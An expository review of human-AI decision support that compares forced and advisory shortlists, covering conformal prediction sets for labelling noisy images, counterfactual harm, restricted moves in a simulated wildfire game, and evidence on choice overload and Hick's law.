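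The ranks show the direction and consistency of an effect but not its size, so a tau of +0.51 could mean that automation raised accuracy by 2 points or by 20. The averages also hide disagreement between experiments. Of the 11 that measured situation awareness, five found that it fell with more automation, four found no effect, and two, including Endsley and Kaber's, found that it rose.

In this analysis, "performance after the automation broke down" means how well people did the task by hand once the aid had stopped working altogether. It does not cover cases where the aid gave wrong advice. The analysts counted errors of omission and commission as signs of poor situation awareness instead. Losing the ability to do the task unaided is a different problem from following a bad recommendation, and a design that solves one may not solve the other. Practice without the aid might preserve manual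 skill, for example, but it would not make a wrong ranking easier to spot. The −0.34 is therefore indirect evidence at best about what happens when a shortlist is wrong.

The analysts looked separately at six experiments in which the automation went from supplying information to selecting an action. The trade-off was much steeper in these, at +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 after a breakdown. They advised designers to keep people involved in selecting and carrying out actions wherever a breakdown would be serious. But only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Manzey's research group, so there is very little evidence behind the −0.90. The targeting and icing experiments, which tested wrong advice directly, are better evidence for the boundary between information and action.

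### What changed along with the number of options

These experiments rarely varied the number of options alone, which is the main objection to using them to decide how many options an aid should show. An aid that shows only one option usually also recommends it, and so takes over the selection. In some systems, it also restricts what the person may do. The meta-analysis cannot separate these effects because it ranks them all as more automation.

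| Comparison | What changed |
|---|---|
| Targeting: unranked list to full ranked list | Ranking, and how visible the raw data were |
| Targeting: full ranked list to three options to one | Number of options |
| Icing: status display to command display | Whether the aid described the problem or gave the response |
| Flight planning: sketching to automatic suggestion | Who found the first route, when it appeared and how many routes the pilot started with |
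| Moving targets: decision support to rigid system | Whether the person could add options |

The three ranked displays in the targeting task come closest to isolating the effect of the number of options. Among them, fewer options meant more accurate choices when the aid was right, and wrong advice seriously reduced accuracy with all three. But the type of error also changed with the length of the list. When a single recommendation was wrong, the person had to find the right pairing on the map. A shortlist of three could be wrong because the best pairing was missing or because it was in second place, where a careful participant could still pick it. The ranked list of all pairings could only have the order wrong. A shorter list therefore gives the person less chance of recovering from an error unless they search outside it.

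Participants in the targeting task could choose a pairing outside the computer's top three, because the map remained in view and they made the choice themselves. In the terms used for decision aids, these were advisory sets. The experiment did not test how people would have done if the computer had refused any other pairing. Testing this would require giving two groups the same shortlist and allowing only one of them to choose from outside it.

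## Labelling images from a forced shortlist

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) asked 2,751 people to label the objects in noisy photographs, with a shortlist of labels provided by a computer. People were more accurate when they had to choose from the shortlist than when they could also choose a label outside it.

A forced shortlist works only if it usually contains the right answer, so the researchers needed a way to control how often it does.

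### Building a shortlist with a known error rate

They used conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a classifier's scores into a set of labels. A classifier is a program that gives every possible label for an image a score between 0 and 1, with higher scores for likelier labels. The method has four steps:

1. Choose α, the share of images for which the shortlist may miss the right label.
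2. Take a calibration set, which is a collection of images whose right labels are already known. For each image, subtract the classifier's score for the right label from 1. The result is close to 0 when the classifier does well and close to 1 when it is badly wrong.
3. Sort the results from smallest to largest. With m calibration images, the threshold is the result in position (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
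4. For a new image, do the same subtraction for every possible label, and keep the labels whose result is at or below the threshold.

Suppose there are 19 calibration images and α is 10%. The threshold is the 18th smallest result, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If that result is 0.85, the shortlist for a new image contains every label that the classifier scores at 0.15 or more. An image that scores 0.55 for cat, 0.30 for dog and 0.10 for bear gets a shortlist of cat and dog. An image that scores 0.97 for cat gets a shortlist of only cat.

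The right label of a new image also has a result, which could fall below all 19 calibration results, above them all, or in any of the 18 gaps between them. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, these 20 positions are equally likely. In 18 of them, the result is no higher than the threshold, so the shortlist contains the right label. Coverage is therefore 18/20, or 90%, which is 1 − α. A poor classifier has the same coverage but produces longer shortlists.

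The guarantee is an average over all images, so coverage may be above 90% on clear photographs and below it on noisy ones. It also holds only if the calibration images are typical of those that people will see later. Even then, the true coverage can miss the target if the calibration set is small. With 120 calibration images and a target of 95%, it will typically be off by about two percentage points.

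### Coverage against difficulty

Lowering α makes the shortlist longer, which raises coverage but leaves the person with more wrong labels to rule out. For a restricted set, where a0 is zero, the earlier equation becomes

accuracy = coverage × accuracy when the right answer is on the shortlist

Three invented settings show the trade-off:

| Coverage | Accuracy when the right answer is on the shortlist | Overall accuracy |
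|---|---|---|
| 99% | 85% | 84% |
| 95% | 93% | 88% |
| 85% | 98% | 83% |

Shortening the list is worthwhile if accuracy (middle column) rises proportionally more than coverage falls. From the first row to the second, coverage falls by 4% of its value and accuracy rises by 9%. From the second to the third, coverage falls by 11% and accuracy rises by only 5%, so the middle setting is the best of the three.

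If the shortlist always contains every label, people are working unaided. If it always contains only the classifier's top choice, they have to choose it, so their accuracy equals the classifier's. A restricted shortlist achieves complementarity if some length between these extremes gives higher accuracy than both.

### The strict and lenient versions

The photographs came from a collection of 1,200 images to which other researchers had added visual noise. Each showed an object from one of 16 everyday categories, such as chair, knife or elephant. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez used a noise level at which people sometimes mislabel the images. Unaided, people labelled 76.0% of the images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the classifier alone.

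The researchers set aside 120 random images for calibration. They then worked out every shortlist that conformal prediction could produce for each image, which gave 19,200 pairs of image and shortlist, or 16 per image. Participants labelled the images by choosing from these shortlists. They made 194,407 choices, about ten per pair and 70 per person.

Because the experiment covered every possible pair, the researchers could calculate accuracy for any value of α from people's actual choices. Otherwise they would have needed a separate experiment for each value, or a mathematical model of how people choose. An earlier study from the same group had relied on such a model.

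In the strict version, participants could pick only a label on the shortlist, which made it a restricted set. The lenient version made the shortlist an advisory set by adding an "Other" option that let participants pick a label outside it, as Babbar, Bhatt and Weller had suggested in *On the Utility of Prediction Sets in Human-AI Teams* (2022). At high values of α, the shortlist can be empty because no label passes the threshold. When this happened, participants in both versions could choose from all 16 labels.

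The strict version produced higher accuracy at every α value where the shortlists were competitive. At higher values, both versions approached unaided accuracy because more of the shortlists were empty. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez plot the two accuracies as curves but don't state the size of the gap, so the practical importance of the difference is less clear than its direction.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reuses some of these data and reports results for one point on the scale, 95% coverage. With these shortlists, people were about 85% accurate on a sample of the images, compared with about 77% unaided. The shortlists clearly helped, but people using them did no better than the classifier alone. To beat it at this coverage, they would have to be right on more than 89% of the images whose shortlist contains the right label (0.848 / 0.95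 = 0.893). Whether a person adds anything to the classifier therefore depends on finding a good value of α.

### Why the freedom to leave the shortlist did harm

With the "Other" option, people can label an image correctly when the shortlist omits the right label, but they can also reject a shortlist that contains it. In their appendix, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez report that, in the lenient version, choices where people found the right label even though the shortlist omitted it were consistently rarer than choices where the right label was on the shortlist and people got it wrong. De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, give this as the reason the lenient version did worse.

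The count fits the explanation but does not fully establish it. Some people who got a covered image wrong had picked another label on the shortlist, and they could have made the same mistake in the strict version. Only the errors that the restriction would have prevented count in its favour. Let c be the coverage. When the right label is on the shortlist, let s be people's accuracy in the strict version and f their accuracy in the lenient version. Let w be their accuracy in the lenient version when it is missing. The strict version is better if

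c × (s − f) > (1 − c) × w

In a made-up example, c is 95%, s is 93%, f is 90% and w is 40%. People label 88.4% of images correctly in the strict version and 87.5% in the lenient one. In every 100 images, the "Other" option lets people correct 2 labels but leads them to mislabel almost 3 images they would have got right by choosing from the shortlist.

With these numbers, the strict version is better only while coverage is above about 93%. If the photographs became noisier than the calibration images and coverage fell to 85%, the strict version would score 79% and the lenient version 82.5%, even if s, f and w stayed the same. A designer who uses the strict version therefore needs to keep checking coverage, which is harder than in the lenient version because people cannot show disagreement by choosing "Other".

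To use the option well, people have to know when to distrust the shortlist, and they get little help with this. The 95% coverage is a rate across all shortlists, so people cannot use it to judge how likely a particular one is to be wrong. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) makes a related criticism, that the best way for a decision maker to use a conformal set is not well defined. In the strict version, people still have to choose among the labels, but they do not have to decide whether to trust the shortlist.

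Unlike people in the cockpit experiments, who followed wrong advice because they did not check it, people labelling images sometimes lost accuracy by departing from correct advice. They may have been too confident in their own reading of a noisy image, or unaware of how rarely the shortlist failed. The counts are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Do shorter shortlists always help?

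The case for shortening a shortlist assumes that removing wrong labels never makes the right one harder to choose. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call this monotonicity and distinguish two versions. Each version compares a shortlist with a shorter one drawn from it that still contains the right label.

Interventional monotonicity means that people are, on average, at least as likely to be right with the shorter shortlist. An experiment can test this by giving different people shortlists of different lengths. Counterfactual monotonicity is the stronger claim that anyone who was right with the longer shortlist would also have been right with the shorter one, if everything else had been the same. No experiment can test this directly, because nobody can make the same choice twice without the first affecting the second.

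The researchers had too few answers to get reliable estimates for single images, so they tested the average version by dividing the images into five groups by difficulty and the participants into a more accurate and a less accurate half. When the shortlist contained the right label, both halves were more accurate with shorter shortlists, except on easy images. People were almost always right on those whatever the length, so shortening the list could not help much. Because these results are averages over groups, people may still have been more accurate with a longer shortlist on some individual images.

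The stronger version makes it much quicker to find the best shortlist length. With 120 calibration images there are 120 possible thresholds, and nobody knows in advance which will give the highest accuracy. An obvious method is to try each threshold on a few images, drop those clearly worse than another, and repeat, but people given poor shortlists during the search make avoidable mistakes.

If counterfactual monotonicity holds, one answer gives information about many thresholds. Once the researchers know the right label, they can infer how the same person would have done with other shortlists for that image:

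| Outcome with the shortlist tried | With a shorter shortlist | With a longer shortlist |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the right label was missing | Wrong | Wrong if the right label is still missing, otherwise unknown |
| Wrong, although the right label was on it | Wrong if the right label is now missing, otherwise unknown | Wrong |
| Right | Right if the right label is still on it, otherwise wrong | Unknown |

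In every row, at least one direction is completely settled. The search therefore starts with the middle threshold, which settles about half of the others, and then tries the middle of those that remain. About seven answers, rather than 120, are enough to learn something about all 120 thresholds. The theoretical limit on the number of correct answers lost during the search then grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of thresholds, rather than with the square root of the number itself.

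The researchers tested the search by replaying participants' answers on the 1,080 images outside the calibration set. Over 30 runs, the search lost clearly fewer correct answers than the same methods without the shortcut. The thresholds it found also gave higher accuracy than the threshold from the group's earlier method, which relied on a model of how people choose.

They then shuffled each image's right and wrong answers among the shortlists that contained the right label, to break the assumption. Even with every image shuffled, one form of the search found a threshold whose accuracy was only 3.8% below the best. This suggests that the search can tolerate many violations of the assumption. But shuffling mostly removes the link between shortlist length and accuracy rather than reversing it, so the test provides little evidence about tasks in which people do better with longer lists.

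### People who would have been right

A forced shortlist can make a person mislabel an image they would have labelled correctly on their own. For example, someone who recognises a bear in a noisy image has to label it a cat or a dog if those are the only choices. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm, which occurs when a person labels an image correctly without the system but would have got it wrong with it.

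Measuring this harm seems to require two independent answers from the same person to the same image, unless counterfactual monotonicity holds. Under that assumption, a person who is right when choosing from all 16 labels will also be right with any shortlist that contains the right label, so harm can occur only when the shortlist omits it. Before anyone uses the system, developers can then estimate the harm by counting the correct unaided answers that the shortlist would have ruled out.

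In the middle setting, coverage is 95%, and accuracy is 93% when the right label is on the shortlist. In 100 images, the shortlist omits the right label 5 times. If unaided people would have got 2 of those 5 right, the harm is 2 images in 100. If unaided accuracy is 76%, correct answers rise by about 12, from 76 to about 88, so about 14 wrong answers must have become right while 2 right answers became wrong.

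This estimate depends on the version of monotonicity that nobody can test. If only the average version holds, some people may do worse with a shorter shortlist even though it includes the right label, as long as others do better. The harm is then at least the 2 images already counted. For the upper limit, Straitouri and colleagues add all the images that people got wrong unaided and whose right label is on the shortlist. The example has 21 of these, so the harm could be anywhere from 2 to 23 images in 100.

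They report that the gap between the limits is often large in real data too. Testing the system on people would narrow it. In the example, people who have to choose from the shortlist make only about 7 errors on the 95 images whose correct label is on it. The restriction can't have caused more than those 7 or so errors on these images, so the total harm is at most about 9 images in 100.

Straitouri and colleagues also give a method for keeping the average harm below a chosen cap. The developer collects n unaided answers and counts how many right ones a threshold would have ruled out. The threshold is acceptable if that count plus one, divided by n + 1, does not exceed the cap. With 120 answers and a cap of 1%, the shortlists cannot rule out any right answers, because even one would give 2/121, or 1.7%. A larger calibration set allows less cautious thresholds. This version of the guarantee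 again relies on counterfactual monotonicity.

They tested the method with five classifiers, whose accuracy ranged from 69% to 85%, and then on the 2,751 participants' answers. Every threshold that removed any labels caused some harm. When they capped harm at 1%, the shortlists that gave the highest accuracy exceeded the cap. A designer who wants harm that low therefore has to accept longer shortlists and lower overall accuracy.

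Whether a developer should accept that loss depends on the task. If the only aim is to label as many photographs correctly as possible, losing 2 right answers to gain 14 is worthwhile. It is harder to defend if the 2 lost answers are correct diagnoses that a doctor had made but could not enter. The measure counts all errors as equally serious, and a cap on average harm does not prevent the harm from falling mainly on one group.

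### Letting the person propose labels first

Another way to reduce this harm is to build the shortlist from the person's own suggestions. *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes shortlists that a person and an AI system build together. *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works for a single exchange. The person first names the answers that seem plausible, and the system then applies one threshold to those answers and another to all the others.

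Two thresholds let the developer control two error rates separately. The first is how often the system removes the right answer when the person had proposed it. The second is how often the system fails to add the right answer when the person had missed it. For example, a developer might limit the first rate to 5% and the second to 30%. The best shortlists are the shortest that meet both limits.

Noorani and colleagues extend the method to conversations in which the person and the system revise their lists several times. Because people may change their suggestions in response to the system, a calibration set collected beforehand is no longer reliable. Their version instead adjusts the thresholds after each case, once the right answer is known. It kept both error rates at their set levels in simulated medical diagnosis and in a picture-reasoning task with crowdsourced participants. Raising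 or lowering those levels predictably changed the accuracy of people's final decisions.

Having people propose labels first protects those who already have the right answer in mind, but it gives them more work. In Endsley and Kaber's moving-target task, people performed worse when they and the computer both generated options. Proposing labels first may therefore suit a diagnosis better than a decision that must be made in a few seconds.

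### Leaving out the likeliest label

A conformal shortlist always follows the classifier's ranking, so it can contain the top label or the top two, but never the second and third without the first. De Toni and colleagues show that this can exclude the best shortlist, because including a label that people often choose by mistake may do more harm than good, even if it is the most likely answer.

Their example has three labels, A, B and C, which have a 40%, 35% and 25% chance of being right. When A is right, people choose among the three at random. When B or C is right, people choose it 60% of the time and A the other 40%. If a label is missing, they choose among the others in the same proportions as before.

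| Shortlist | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% |
| A, B | 75% | 41% |
| A, B, C | 100% | 49% |
| B, C | 60% | 60% |

Conformal prediction can produce only the first three. People are most accurate with the fourth because, without A to distract them, they always distinguish B from C. The fourth list has much lower coverage than the full list, so high coverage is not a good aim in itself.

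The fourth shortlist also causes a lot of counterfactual harm. Unaided, people would have been right in a third of the cases in which A is the answer, or 13 of every 100 cases overall. With the shortlist, they get all 13 wrong, but they get 24 others right that they would have got wrong unaided. A designer who cares about harm as well as accuracy may therefore find the most accurate shortlist unacceptable.

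The best shortlist is also hard to compute. With 16 labels there are 65,535 possible shortlists, which a computer can check one by one, but each extra label doubles the number. De Toni and colleagues prove the problem is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case quickly as the number of labels grows. Even finding a shortlist close to the best one is hard in general.

Their practical alternative is a greedy algorithm. For every k, it adds the classifier's top k labels to a shortlist one at a time, each time choosing the label that raises the estimated accuracy most or lowers it least. It keeps the shortlist with the highest estimated accuracy from any step. Each round ends with all k labels on the shortlist, so the search includes every non-empty conformal shortlist, and its choice can never have a lower estimated accuracy than any of those.

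The estimate needs data on which labels people confuse. De Toni and colleagues took these from people's unaided answers to the noisy photographs and used them to simulate choices from shortlists. The table gives average accuracy at four noise levels, with the best conformal method at each.

| Noise level | Simulated person alone | Classifier alone | Best conformal shortlists | Greedy shortlists |
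|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 95.7% | 95.7% |
| 95 | 85.9% | 89.5% | 94.6% | 95.1% |
| 110 | 77.1% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| 125 | 60.3% | 79.2% | 86.0% | 87.4% |

With either kind of shortlist, the simulated person was more accurate at every level than the person or the classifier alone, which is complementarity. The greedy algorithm adds at most 1.4 points to the accuracy achieved with conformal prediction. It also had an advantage that it would not have in practice, because it used the same model of human choice that generated the simulated answers, and real people may not follow that model. In the harm study, Straitouri and colleagues compared a model of the same type with the answers of the 2,751 participants and found a gap in accuracy, although the overall pattern was the same. The simulations are therefore better evidence about which shortlists to try than about how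 accurate people would be with them.

### Online workers and noisy photographs

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez call their participants experts, but these were online workers recruited through Prolific, a website for research studies, and paid £9 an hour. This matters little for recognising cats and chairs, which almost everyone can do. The comparison with a specialist is weaker because the workers and the classifier had the same evidence, a single noisy image. A doctor may have information that the classifier lacks, such as a patient's history or something noticed during an examination. The doctor would then find the right answer outside the shortlist more often, which would raise w in the earlier inequality and might make the lenient version better.

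The researchers acknowledge that they tested one task with one set of images, and recommend studies with specialists such as doctors. They also point out that such studies would be expensive, as their own experiment cost £7,150 without any specialists.

Much of the later work reused existing answers to the same photographs, including the studies of harm and of greedy shortlists and *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025), which combines the answers of several people. Agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among experiments with different people and tasks. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) ran a new randomised trial in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, but it compared conformal shortlists with shortlists of a fixed length.

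Giacchetta and colleagues ran the closest recent study to a replication, recruiting 545 new participants for two tasks, one of which used the noisy photographs. Each person labelled 20 images and could see a conformal shortlist at 95% coverage for at most 6 or 14 of them. Either participants chose when to request a shortlist, or a program showed one for the images where it predicted the most improvement in their answers. Accuracy was 80% when the program selected the images and 77% when participants did (p = 0.025).

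The shortlists were advisory, but participants chose a label from them 91% of the time when the program decided to show one and 93% of the time when they had asked for one. Giacchetta and colleagues also calculated that replacing the person's answer with the classifier's prediction whenever the program showed a shortlist would have raised accuracy from 80% to 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.058). This calculation does not test a forced shortlist, because it removes the person's choice altogether on those images.

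The evidence comparing strict and lenient shortlists thus still comes mainly from the original experiment. Newer evidence for restriction itself comes from a different kind of task. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) limited the moves people could make in a game.

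## Fighting a simulated wildfire with some moves removed

Unlike labelling a photograph, fighting a fire takes many decisions, and each one changes the choices that follow. Straitouri and colleagues tested whether a forced shortlist also helps in this kind of task. In their game, a wildfire spreads across a map, and at every step a computer limits which parts of the fire the player may put out.

The map is a grid of 10 by 10 tiles, each healthy, burning or burnt. At each step the player clicks on one burning tile to extinguish it, which turns it burnt. Burning tiles left alone go out after three steps, but until then they can set fire to their neighbours. Each healthy tile shows between one and nine trees, and tiles with more trees catch fire more easily. If a tile has three trees, each burning neighbour has a 30% chance of igniting it at every step, so two burning neighbours together have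 a 51% chance (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left.

The player therefore has to judge which burning tile threatens the most forest. A fire about to go out may not be worth a move, while one beside dense woodland may be urgent. The aid fades some burning tiles, which the player cannot select. The remaining burning tiles are the action set for that step in the series of decisions.

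### Which moves stay

The aid relies on an agent, a program that learned the game by trial and error over 150,000 simulated games. The agent scores every possible move by estimating how well the game would go if the player made that move and the agent then played the rest. The aid rescales these scores to between 0 and 1, then keeps the best move and any other move whose score, after a small random boost, is within a set distance ε of the best.

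Suppose the four best moves score 1.00, 0.95, 0.88 and 0.40. If ε is 0.10 and we ignore the boost, a move needs a score of at least 0.90 to stay available. The player can choose between the first two moves, and the aid fades the other tiles. Raising ε to 0.12 would bring back the third move. At ε = 1 the player can choose any burning tile, and at ε = 0 usually only the agent's highest-scoring move is left.

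The same value of ε can leave the player with only one move, if that move is much better than the others, or with six, if six are almost equal. Unlike some conformal shortlists, the set is never empty, because it always contains the agent's first choice. But its coverage is not guaranteed, because calibration would require knowing the best move at each step of this game, which nobody does.

The idea of offering several actions that are nearly equally good is older. *Clinician-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Tang, Modi and colleagues, 2020) applied it to medical treatments, so that clinicians could take account of side effects and patients' preferences. *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes* (Milani Fard and Pineau, 2014) had used a stricter rule, which required the final result to stay within ε of the best possible even if the user always picked the worst permitted action.

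The wildfire rule evaluates one move at a time, so small losses can add up. If each of 20 moves lost half a tile more than the best move would have, the player would lose 10 extra tiles without making an obviously bad choice. Straitouri and colleagues therefore measure how well people play at different values of ε.

### Finding the best ε

Without the random boost, the third move in the example would be absent at every ε below 0.12 and then suddenly appear. The boost removes this jump. At each step, the aid adds the same random amount to every score except the best one. About two-thirds of the time, the amount is less than 0.01. The third move then becomes gradually more likely to stay:

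| ε | Boost the third move needs | Chance that it stays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.02 | 5% |
| 0.11 | 0.01 | 32% |
| 0.115 | 0.005 | 62% |
| 0.12 | None | 100% |

A small change in ε only slightly changes how often each set appears, so people's average results also change smoothly. Games played at one value therefore give information about nearby values. The shortcut from the image-labelling study would not work here, because a single different move changes the rest of the game.

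The search adapts a technique called zooming, from *Multi-Armed Bandits in Metric Spaces* (2008). With the settings that Straitouri and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into halves, and collect the results of four games at the midpoint of each, 0.25 and 0.75.
2. Drop a half if its result is so much worse than the other's that it is unlikely to contain the best ε, given how quickly results can change.
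3. Split whatever remains in half again and test the new midpoints, with four times as many games at each.
4. Continue until the budget of games runs out, and choose the midpoint with the best average.

The researchers tested the search on games that people had already played. Over 100 runs, it found better values of ε than a method that spread the same number of games evenly over 100 values. It is less clear how much the search would save a developer, because the run they show in detail used 30,000 results, almost twice the number of games people had played.

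Their proof of smoothness also sets too loose a limit to guide the search in practice. With the game's settings, that limit lets the average result change by more than 15,000 tiles when ε changes by 0.01, though the map has only 100 tiles. The researchers ran the search with a far tighter limit, which the proof does not justify.

### A large gain over people, a small one over the agent

The 1,600 participants, recruited through Prolific, completed a tutorial and a comprehension test, then played ten games each. The researchers doubled the pay of the top-scoring 10%. The 16,000 games covered 40 values of ε, with 400 games at each. About three-quarters of these values were between 0 and 0.3, where simulated players had done best in earlier tests.

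At the best setting, people with restricted moves earned an average reward 29.65% better than people without restrictions and 2.31% better than the agent. The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, with later losses counting slightly less, so these percentages are roughly the reductions in tiles lost. For example, if people without restrictions lost 50 tiles per game, the agent would lose about 36.0 and people with restrictions about 35.2.

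This is complementarity, but the agent alone could have achieved about 94% of the improvement over unaided play. The 30% figure is therefore a good reason to use the agent, but only the 2% figure supports keeping a person in the game.

Even so, people's improvement on the agent is notable, because they did much worse than it when they played alone. With the aid, they could overrule the agent only by choosing moves it rated nearly as highly, so a poor decision usually did little harm.

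The unaided players were also beginners, with a tutorial and at most ten games of practice. More experienced players would probably improve less on their unaided scores, although they might improve more on the agent's score.

### Whether people really beat the agent

The 2.31% gain could be partly due to how the researchers found the best setting. One end of the scale is almost the same as letting the agent play, and the other is unaided play. The best of 40 averages is therefore likely to look at least as good as both, even if people contribute nothing. It is also likely to be an overestimate, because a setting can come first partly by luck. If the number of tiles lost had a standard deviation of 20, an average over 400 games would have a standard error of one tile. That is more than the 0.8 tiles separating the assisted players from the agent in the example.

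Some evidence goes against this explanation. Assisted players did better than the agent at several values of ε, so the result does not depend on one lucky setting. When the researchers combined the games with ε between 0.08 and 0.12, the difference between assisted players and the agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01). The assisted players' results were also better across the whole distribution, as well as on average. However, the researchers do not describe fixing this range in advance or checking it with new games. A second round of games at ε = 0.10, compared with the agent on the same maps, would give a more reliable estimate.

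If the gain is real, it is not obvious what people contributed. Straitouri and colleagues designed their method for cases where a person has information the agent lacks, such as a doctor who has talked to the patient. But the agent in this game receives the game's state, and neither the main text nor the appendix identifies anything that only the players could see. Most likely, the agent's scores contain errors, and people corrected some of them when choosing between moves with similar scores. If so, people would have less to correct with a better-trained agent.

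People might contribute more in a real fire. A commander might know from a radio call that residents are trapped in one street, while the agent has data only on the spread of the flames. But the agent might also have removed that street from the action set. Restricting people's options can therefore be dangerous when it prevents them from acting on information the agent lacks, just as it can force someone to mislabel an image they recognise.

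The researchers acknowledge that they tested a single toy task and used the same ε in every state. The size of the action set depends on the gaps between the agent's scores, but not on how reliable those scores are. If the agent scores a bad move far above the others in an unusual fire, it may leave the player only that move, just when the player most needs a choice. Varying ε by situation might avoid this, if the system could recognise such cases.

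The study also doesn't show how removing moves affected the speed of people's decisions. The researchers recorded the state of the game, the player's move and the reward at each step, but they report no decision times. People may have decided faster with fewer tiles to compare, or they may have spent longer on close choices. The fire in the game also advances in turns, whereas a real fire keeps spreading while the commander thinks.

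### Highlighting the same moves

The experiment shows that the whole system helped, but not that people needed to be prevented from choosing the other tiles. The improvement might have come from the agent's information rather than the restriction. To test this, the researchers would have needed a second group that saw the same faded tiles but could click on any tile. A third group could have seen one recommended tile and been free to ignore it.

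Milani Fard and Pineau tested highlighting alone in a different game. Players had ten clicks to reach as many Wikipedia pages containing a target word as they could. They could click on any word in a page, and the system searched for it and opened one of the top eight results at random. For some players, the computer highlighted words from its set of nearly optimal actions, with ε set to 0.1. The table gives the average number of pages with the target word that each group reached.

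| Target word | Computer alone | People alone | People with highlighting | p-value, with and without highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marriage | 1.88 | 1.94 | 2.63 | 0.012 |
| Military | 4.72 | 4.86 | 5.61 | 0.049 |
| Book | 3.77 | 3.67 | 4.39 | 0.014 |
| Animal | 2.50 | 3.18 | 3.42 | 0.46 |

For the first three words, people with highlighting did clearly better than both the computer and unaided people, although they were free to ignore the hints. They were 7 to 11 seconds faster on three of the four words, but 4 seconds slower on "book". For "animal", where the computer was much worse than people, its hints made no significant difference. The researchers tried seven words but did not collect enough data on the other three.

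Complementarity does not always require a restriction. But this result may not carry over to the wildfire game, because the computer in the Wikipedia game was no better than the players. It treated Wikipedia as 20 topics and picked at random among the keywords of the best one, while people could read the page and understand the words. In the wildfire game, the agent was much better than unaided people, so choosing a move outside its shortlist would usually have been a mistake. If people did this often, as some did when labelling images, highlighting the shortlist would probably produce a smaller gain than restricting people to it.

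A single recommendation could do worse still in a task with many steps. Dieckow and Murena (2026), in *Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users*, show that suggesting the best action at each step can lead to worse results than giving no help, if the user may accept or reject each suggestion. For example, the best first move in a fire might sacrifice one area to save another two moves later. A player who accepts the first suggestion but rejects the second loses both areas. Their evidence comes from theory and a toy environment. They propose estimating how likely the user is to accept a suggestion and what the user will do otherwise. The agent's scores in the wildfire game have the same weakness as step-by-step suggestions, because they are calculated as if the agent will make all the later moves.

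Another option is to teach people instead of guiding each move. *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* describes an algorithm that finds good strategies in records of past decisions and turns them into short tips. For instance, a player might learn to ignore fires that are about to go out. Straitouri and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers could test tips, highlighting or a single recommendation in the same game. The original experiment cost £5,280, so such a comparison would be fairly cheap.

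## Lists of different lengths: whether more options make decisions worse

Players in the wildfire game did better with fewer moves to choose from, but the aid had removed mostly poor moves, so the result does not show that a long list is harmful in itself. To test that, a researcher has to vary the number of options without changing their quality, and define what counts as a worse decision.

A driver whose navigation software offers twelve routes instead of three may take longer to decide, pick a slower route, give up and follow the usual road, or feel less satisfied with the choice. Any of these can happen without the others. A driver who takes longer to decide may find a faster route, and one who enjoys having twelve routes may still choose badly. The best-known evidence against long lists comes from studies of shoppers, which measured willingness to choose and satisfaction. Most of these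 studies could not measure accuracy because they had no right answer.

### Time to decide

In 1952, the British psychologist William Edmund Hick published experiments in which people sat before ten lamps, each with its own key, and pressed the matching key when a lamp came on. Hick's law describes how their reaction time T grew with the number of equally likely options, n:

T = a + b·log2(n + 1)

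Here a is the time that does not depend on the number of options, such as the time needed to see the light and move a finger, and b is the time added whenever n + 1 doubles. The extra 1 allows for the person's uncertainty about whether any lamp will come on. More recent work usually leaves it out and uses log2(n), according to *Probabilistic Decision Making with Spikes*.

In an invented example, a is 200 milliseconds and b is 150. With three options, the person takes 200 + 150 × log2(4) = 500 milliseconds. With seven options they take 650, and with fifteen they take 800. Each step more than doubles the number of options but adds the same 150 milliseconds.

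The actual delay from adding options can be even smaller. *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing* describes a pilot test in which six young adults reached for whichever button a light indicated. They took about 300 milliseconds with one button, and each doubling of the number of buttons added 31 milliseconds. When they had to reach for the opposite button instead, each doubling added 68 milliseconds. Going from one button to eight, which is three doublings, therefore added 93 milliseconds when they reached for the indicated button and 204 when they reached for the opposite one.

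In some tasks, having more options does not slow people down. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites experiments in which well-trained people reacted equally fast however many options there were. Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues (2005) explain in *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection of verbal name* that eye movements are another exception.

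Hick's law also does not apply to most choices made with a decision aid. Hick's participants knew which key was right as soon as they saw the lamp, whereas a person with a list of routes has to read and compare them. *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism* points out that as the number of options increases, decision time may stay the same or grow logarithmically, linearly or even exponentially, depending on how much processing each option needs. Finding the best option is among the slower cases because the person has to evaluate all of them.

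With the invented values above, Hick's law predicts that going from 3 options to 20 adds only 0.36 seconds. If each option takes half a second to read, the 17 extra options add 8.5 seconds. A designer who used Hick's law to justify the longer list would badly underestimate the delay, and a supervisor with a ten-second deadline might not finish reading the list.

### Willingness to choose, and satisfaction

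Choice overload is the idea that too many options make people less willing to choose, or less happy with what they chose. The standard example comes from *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), in which Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper set up a tasting table in a Californian grocery shop with either 6 or 24 jams. 60% of passing shoppers stopped at the larger display, compared with 40% at the smaller one. But only 3% of those who stopped at the larger display bought a jar, compared with 30% at the smaller one.

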